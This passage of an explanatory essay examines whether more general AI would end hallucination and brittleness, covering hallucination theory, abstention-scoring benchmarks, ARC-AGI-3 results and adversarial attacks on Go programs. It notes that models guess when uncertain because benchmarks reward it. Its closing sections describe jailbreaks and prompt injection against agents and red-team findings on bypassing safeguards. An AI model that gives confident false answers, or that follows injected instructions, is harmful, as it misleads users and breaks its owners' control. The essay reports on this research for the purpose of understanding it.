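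Kalai and colleagues start with deciding whether a given statement is true, a task that looks easier than writing. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Any language model can take this test. It assigns a probability to every statement it could produce, so an examiner can set a cut-off and count a statement as "judged true" if its probability is above it. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. For a birthday this is 1/364, or about 0.27%. They then prove a link between the model's mistakes on the test and the falsehoods it produces when it writes:

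share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses. The valid responses to a question about a birthday are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does.

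Suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the falsehoods and wrongly rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, so it misjudges 10% of the test. Each falsehood it accepts has a probability above the cut-off, which is one divided by the number of falsehoods, so these falsehoods make up more than a tenth of the model's output. If δ is close to zero, the rejected true statements imply that another tenth of the output lies below the cut-off. Nearly all of that must be false, because there are too few true statements to fill it at such low probabilities. At least about 20% of the output is therefore false, twice the share of the test it misjudged.

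Training tends to keep δ small, because if too much of a model's output lay above the cut-off, scaling down those probabilities would reduce the training penalty. The bound therefore applies to base models, the networks produced by the first stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can avoid hallucination entirely, contrary to a common claim. A program that combined a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and output "I don't know" in all other cases, would never hallucinate. It would also be extremely narrow and a poor model of human language, with a large δ.

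### Facts without a pattern

How often a model misjudges statements depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "greetings" from "greatings" and apply the same patterns to words it has rarely seen. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so if the training text never mentions it, a model of any size can only guess or abstain.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. A naturalist who has caught 100 butterflies, 20 of them the only specimen of their species, can expect the next butterfly to belong to a new species about 20% of the time. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training text appear only once, about 20% of further questions about birthdays will be about people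 whose birthdays the text omits. A base model should then hallucinate on at least about 20% of those further questions.

The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from that figure. With 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, the corrections total about two percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. The theorem assumes an idealised case in which the training text has no errors, each fact is stated in only one way, and the facts are independent of one another. Real training text contains mistakes, so they expect real base models to do worse. Training text repeats Einstein's birthday so often that models seldom get it wrong.

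Some false answers have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. The question contains the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Better reasoning fixed that error, but it would not have helped with the birthday question.

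### Why models still guess after further training

Developers could use the second stage of training to teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent they do. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit on a scale that might still rank an honest "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

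Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *c* can then expect

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*.

Suppose the model is 60% sure and the threshold is 0.75. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The model can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. Under plain right-or-wrong marking it can expect 0.6 points from answering, so it should guess. The best choice at 60% confidence changes with the threshold as follows:

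| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected points from answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks, including those for programming, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. Stating the threshold also lets researchers check whether a model adjusts to it. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right.

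This part of their explanation is an argument from incentives. It shows that guessing maximises the score on most benchmarks, but not how much of the hallucination in any particular product comes from developers pursuing those scores. However, a developer could test the remedy by training two copies of a model under different marking schemes and comparing them.

### Calibration, abstention and checking sources

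A general system is supposed to help because it would have accurate confidence in its answers, abstain when that confidence was low, and look up what it did not know. It could not deduce a missing fact such as Kalai's birthday, which neither DeepSeek-V3 nor a brilliant stranger could work out.

A model can be well calibrated without being general. Calibration is a by-product of training a network to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 as an example. Before reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its success rate well. They matched less well afterwards. GPT-4 had not become less general in between, so the loss came from how OpenAI trained it. Rabanser and colleagues also showed that calibration alone is not enough to identify which answers are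 wrong.

Abstention needs even less, as MYCIN's reply to unfamiliar bacteria showed. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on one widely used test of factual recall in September 2026. The model has a billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems have. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so this result is little evidence that the small model is useful. But it shows that a developer can get a model to abstain without making it general.

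Abstaining at the right moments is harder. A narrow program can compare a question with a list of what it covers, but a chatbot that takes questions on any subject needs an estimate of its own knowledge of each one. This is the best argument that generality matters here, because the estimate is a form of metacognition and has to be as broad as the questions.

Current models may already have much of this ability without using it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's internal activity helped predict whether its statements were true. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If Anthropic is right, the fault in those cases lies in the model's tendencies, and more capability would not necessarily correct it, though different training might.

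To check sources, a model needs a search tool, which any developer can add through the harness. It must also choose a good source, read it correctly and detect when the source does not support the claim. Those skills are closer to what people mean by general intelligence, and the measurements of models with search suggest that much of the remaining difficulty lies in them.

### Error and abstention rates without search

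AA-Omniscience, the test on which MiniCPM5-1B did so well, covers factual recall in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) calculates the score by subtracting the percentage of questions a model gets wrong from the percentage it gets right, with abstentions counting as zero. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy and published the results as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

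The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. A model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false. The table below shows these quantities separately. The figures for wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

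| Model and date of results | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

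Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right on the revised test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right but had the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46, because it got only about one question in twenty wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

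Generality does not easily explain the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Carbon. Fable recalled more facts than Carbon across the same six fields but still gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon gave no full answer to over a third of the questions. The more likely cause is that Carbon abstains more readily, a tendency developers can influence through training.

Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Deducting one point for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, so a model still gains on average by giving an answer that is 60% likely to be right. If the deduction were three points, Carbon would score about 44 and Fable about 2 on the same responses. With no deduction, Fable would lead by 68 to 59. A lawyer should prefer Carbon unless they will check every citation anyway, in which case they might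 prefer Fable.

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. None of these newer models is among the leaders that Artificial Analysis names on the revised test, so the test's figures may not describe the newest systems. The results do not seem to depend on models having memorised the public questions, since average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models.

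### How the rates have changed

Net scores rose quickly in the test's first year. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, before the revision, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

Much of the gain came from knowing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record that Claude Fable 5 set in June to the number of questions it answered correctly "rather than low hallucinations". (An older model, Opus 4.8, handled 9% of the questions in that run, because Fable's harness passes some requests to it.) More knowledge reduces false answers because it leaves fewer questions to get wrong. A person who expects AGI to know nearly everything can therefore reasonably expect it to hallucinate less. But the remaining questions are obscure,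 and the most knowledgeable models have been among the most prone to guess on those. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model it had tested, but the model also answered 37% of the questions wrongly and left only about 6% without a full answer.

A stronger model sometimes hallucinated more than the one it replaced. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder attributed the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain. The scores that Artificial Analysis listed in August imply an even higher rate of 62%, perhaps because of a different setting. The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer false answers. If a model goes from 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions to 70 right, 18 wrong and 12 abstentions, its rate rises from 40% (20 of the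 50 questions it didn't get right) to 60% (18 of 30).

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a clearer case because it gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that, on factual questions without search, it abstained less often and also gave more right answers, but its net score was slightly lower.

These reversals fit the incentive argument better than the idea that hallucination fades as systems become more general. The low error rate of the newest Google models also fits the incentive argument if their developers trained them with penalties for guessing in mind, but the scores alone don't show whether they did. Tests that penalise invented facts are becoming more common. Anthropic graded Claude Mythos Preview on hard factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own evaluation. Artificial Analysis now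 runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it passes every other check.

### Error rates with search

Web search greatly reduces how often models invent facts. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 initial questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions to imitate a real conversation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, while the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025. The test requires long answers full of checkable claims, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for single questions.

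HalluHard checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of claims unsupported by their sources from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims remained the more serious problem, and they are harder to catch. A reader who looks for an invented article will find nothing, but has to open a real one and read the relevant part to discover that it says something else.

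Models can add information even when they are given the right document. The software company Vectara tests for this by giving every model the same short news articles to summarise. In August 2025 TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported that the share of summaries containing information missing from the article ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 4.9% for GPT-5 mini. Those models are old now, and short articles are about the easiest case. These rates are much lower than those in HalluHard, which suggests that most of the errors there came from finding sources and combining them into a long answer.

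HalluHard also offers some support for the view that more capable models hallucinate less. Without search, the hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus, the largest Claude model tested. Longer reasoning generally reduced errors too, but less reliably. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for mistakes, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

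Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a model graded only on correct answers still scores better by making up an answer than by saying it doesn't know. A general system with a good search tool would have the same incentive.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) raise a different, mathematical objection to the hope that AGI will end hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, they argue that every language model will hallucinate, however its developers build or train it. They define hallucination much more broadly than people usually do. They imagine a world in which a function *f*, which a computer could calculate, gives the only correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates in this world if, however long it is trained, it always answers at least one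 question differently from *f*.

The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists every model in some class, at every stage of its training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and every possible question as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It then constructs a world in which the correct answer to *s*₀ differs from *h*₀'s output, the correct answer to *s*₁ differs from *h*₁'s output, and so on, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. For instance, *h*₅ is wrong about *s*₅ and every question after it.

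This applies to any system that runs on a computer, so it would apply to an AGI. But the truths of the constructed world were chosen to contradict the models. The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible set of truths it gets wrong, but not that the actual truths about birthdays, drugs or court cases form such a set.

The theorem also does not set an error rate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states one reply in its title, and both parts of that reply can be true. If 99.9% of the questions people ask come before the point in the infinite list where a model starts to fail, the model errs on at most 0.1% of the questions it is asked, even though it fails on infinitely many that hardly anyone asks.

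Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge, for example from a database or a search engine. They add that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power. Their proofs guarantee failure on tasks such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which for *n* = 50 has more than a quadrillion entries. Recalling the title of a dissertation requires almost no computation, so the theorem does not cover the kind of invention that troubles most users.

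### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A system could avoid false claims by answering only when certain, but if people trust it, there will be problems that they can solve and it cannot. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning. They define a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim, however often it abstains, and as trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can prove the solution.

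The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. It starts with an AI system, A, built to determine whether computer programs eventually stop. Another program, G, runs A to check whether G itself will stop. If A outputs "it stops", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, including "don't know", G stops at once.

If A answered "it stops", G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G gets some other reply and stops. A person who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that G stops. That person has solved a problem that A cannot solve, because A would make the answer "it stops" false by giving it.

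The proof requires trust in A because it assumes that A is accurate. Someone who doubted A could not rule out that it would answer "it stops" and send G into an endless loop. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that behave randomly, to planning problems and to other properties of programs. They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. If a system always finishes its work and, whenever it answers, gives probabilities within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that people can prove stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system always abstains. Its developers could build a new version that handled G correctly, but someone could then write a new G that calls the new version.

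Like the theorem by Xu and colleagues, this result concerns the worst case. Panigrahy and Sharan say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A hospital could find such a system useful for decades without ever giving it a program designed to contradict it. Their definition of human-level reasoning is stricter than the usual definitions of AGI, which do not require a system to match people on every possible problem. A system could therefore meet those usual definitions, never make a false claim and deserve people's trust, yet still fail on G.

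A similar problem arises for people. If Maria asserts the sentence "Maria will never assert this sentence", it is false. If she never says anything false, she will never assert it, so it is true. Her friends can work that out and say so, but she cannot. This does not show that Maria lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that human reasoning is prone to error and do not claim that it is superior to a machine's.

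Xu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as databases, programmed limits and human control. The measured rates are a better reason for the same advice. A model that gives a false answer to one hard question in five needs someone to check it. If that rate fell to one in a million, a hospital might reasonably drop the check, as it does for many instruments that occasionally fail, even though the theorem would still hold.

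## Unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs

Systems that learn from data can fail on cases their developers did not plan for, as the rule-based system MYCIN did with cholera. Training fits a model to any regularity that helps it predict the training data, and some of those regularities don't hold elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it handles in use.

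Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image, and a developer trains a network on the hospital's images to detect pneumonia. If 95% of the marked images show pneumonia and 95% of the unmarked ones do not, a network that relies only on the mark will be right 95% of the time. It will also score 95% on the images the developer held back for testing, because they come from the same hospital. At a second hospital that uses the same kind of portable machine for everyone, the network will diagnose pneumonia in every patient, so if 10% of them have it, its accuracy will be 10%. The mark is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in training without the skill the developer wanted.

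Language models take shortcuts in arithmetic. In a problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. School problems seldom include unnecessary numbers, and "but five of them" usually introduces a subtraction. A model that has learned this pattern solves ordinary problems but fails when a number is irrelevant. Adding one such clause to each problem cut the models' accuracy by up to 65%.

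A right answer to the kiwi problem from a current model would prove little, because newer models have probably trained on the problem and on discussions of it. A private test is a better check. Guanghan Ning keeps an unpublished set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 did on it in mid-2026. In a game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on data from that genre of puzzle, though Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used. This is one person's benchmark, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but it suggests that two years after the kiwi problem, a leading model could still fail when a task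 differed slightly from familiar ones.

### Learning the rule of a new situation

People take shortcuts too, but they can often work out the rule of an unfamiliar situation from a few examples. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability directly. A system that had it would not need new cases to resemble its training data, which is the main reason to expect AGI to cope with novelty.

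Each puzzle in the original test, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complex. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original and about 300 seconds on one from its successor, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.)

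Models that reason at length before answering have nearly solved both ARC-AGI-1, the original test, and ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026. Models that answer without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

The foundation believes that shortcuts account for some of this progress. It kept the test puzzles private and made each one different, which prevents a model from memorising answers. But a developer can ask a model to invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. A new test puzzle will then be close to one the model has already practised, leaving it little to work out.

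The foundation found evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already seen many puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI test. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the instructions neither named the test nor explained which colour each number represented. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours in the ARC-AGI code. This doesn't show that the developer targeted the test, or how much the familiarity raised the score.

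### What an ARC-AGI-3 environment asks

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and plan a way to win. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

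Only 25 of the environments are public. The foundation made the private ones harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, which is meant to penalise blind trial and error. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count as actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, its score for that level is

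(*h*/*a*)².

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The evaluators stop a run at about that point to save money. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels carry more weight. In an environment with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3 would score (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10%.

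To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each environment for the first time, without instructions. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by their number of actions and used the middle person's count, which was third place if four or five people finished. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player and excludes people who gave up. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that at least two of the ten people completed each one, though in many cases six or more did. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score near 100% would be well above the average person's.

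### From 0.50% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ahead at 0.37%, but its figures come from the original version of the paper, which used a stricter human baseline. A system that finished only the introductory level of a five-level environment, at human efficiency, would earn 6.7%, so the leading models that spring had made very little progress. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

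Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July, nearly four times the previous record. Six weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
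| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The last four scores come from ARC Prize's list, which omits the harness used. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, evidently the adapter result, so the later entries may also come from adapters and cannot reliably be compared with the 62.7%.

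The same list shows that a high score on one test of novelty can be a poor guide to the score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same two tests. Some drop was to be expected, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 require exploration and a long sequence of moves as well as finding a rule. But a system with a general ability to handle the unfamiliar should have kept more of its score when the format changed.

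### The harness dispute

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra stem from a dispute over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reasoning model produces hidden working before each reply. The official harness discarded that working after every action and carried forward only the reply. Sol scored 7.8% this way. OpenAI objected that its customers do not have to use the model like this. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings from OpenAI's programming interface, one that kept the hidden working between actions and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

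OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores. Some coverage, including The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but this comparison does not show that Sol was better.

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. In one early experiment, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The harness gave the model a shortcut on some games, where it could follow a strategy the researchers had worked out. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contained no knowledge about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction, The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings "that are available to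 all API users" if the settings and the cost are reported.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups. The standard harness let the model keep only the notes it wrote. The provider adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortened long conversations.

The 62.7% comes from the same minimal interface that other companies' models used, so it is the figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%. It also partly tests whether the model can decide what is worth writing down. The 99.9% is a better estimate of what a customer could get from the product. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although both the model and the harness had changed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

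The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best score cost about $19,000 in the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. The games were the same in both, so most of Astra's failures in the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

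### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

The results are good evidence that Astra learned the rules of games it had not seen. In the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that tried moves at random could not do that. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out the mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes show that it invented a compact notation for each game, recording for instance which cell to click to rotate a mechanism and in which order to extend or shorten its parts.

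ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Much of ordinary life is different. A manager with an unhappy customer may not know what a good outcome would be, and the same apology can work one day and fail the next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long urged. But he thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

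The models that did well appeared after the format became public, so their developers could have trained them on thousands of similar games. The Decoder raised this possibility for Opus 5, while ARC Prize attributed the model's results to better logical reasoning. The private environments offer some protection because their mechanics differ from the public ones, but the foundation cannot inspect a company's training data. Opus 5's mixed results on Witness are consistent with training on similar games. Nothing comparable is known about GPT-6 Astra or the models that followed it, so it is unclear how much of their progress would remain if the format changed again.

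### Opponents who search for weaknesses

An opponent looks for inputs that make a particular model fail, whereas an unfamiliar game may be hard but was not chosen for that reason. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, a user who asks ten questions a day will meet a failure about once in three years. An attacker who tries 10,000 inputs at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63. An attacker who learns from each attempt can do much better, and can then reuse any failure they find. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against someone who wants it to fail.

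The clearest demonstration came from Go. By 2022 KataGo, a free Go program, was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and reported the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published that year. The attacking program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played badly enough to lose to amateurs.

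In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker's most reliable trick was to draw KataGo into forming a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, and then surround the ring. KataGo did not treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. A good human player would see the threat. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and people could learn it and win without a computer's help.

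In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples of the trick without learning the principle behind it, which is the same fault as answering the kiwi problem correctly only after seeing it.

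The Go results show that a superhuman program can still make a blunder any club player would avoid. Go should have been an easy case, because the rules are fixed and KataGo spent its entire training playing against an opponent. But that opponent was a copy of itself, which did not play the moves that would have exposed the weakness. The results are weaker evidence about AGI, because KataGo is a narrow system. Someone who expects generality to help could argue that a general reasoner would stop after losing a few games in the same strange way and work out what was happening. Language models are a better test of that argument.

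### Malicious instructions to language models

Attackers use two methods against language models. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection targets someone else's agent by placing instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's text in the same context window and has to determine which to follow.

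*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 leading agents, and more than 60,000 led an agent to break its rules, for example by giving out private data. About 3.3% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. When the researchers made a standard test from the attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

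In the competition, Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its size, capability or the amount of reasoning it did. If general intelligence were the remedy, more capable agents should have been clearly harder to fool. However, these were models from early 2025, and all of them would look weak on ARC-AGI-3 today.

Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs has improved where developers have worked on it specifically. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The underlying model was the same in both conditions, so the gain did not come from making it more capable. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four participants got through all eight stages.

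The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. For requests about biological weapons, though, this took them about 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. The added time puts the attack beyond many people who might want to use it. The institute credited better safeguards for the increase, but progress was uneven across companies and types of request.

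More recent evidence points the same way but is thinner. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI states that it changed how both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of that report, adds that the change only partly solved the problem. He quotes no success rates, so the size of the setback is unclear. But GPT-6.2 also scored 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, the best result yet. If skill with unfamiliar games brought resistance to malicious instructions, one would not expect that resistance to decline in this model.

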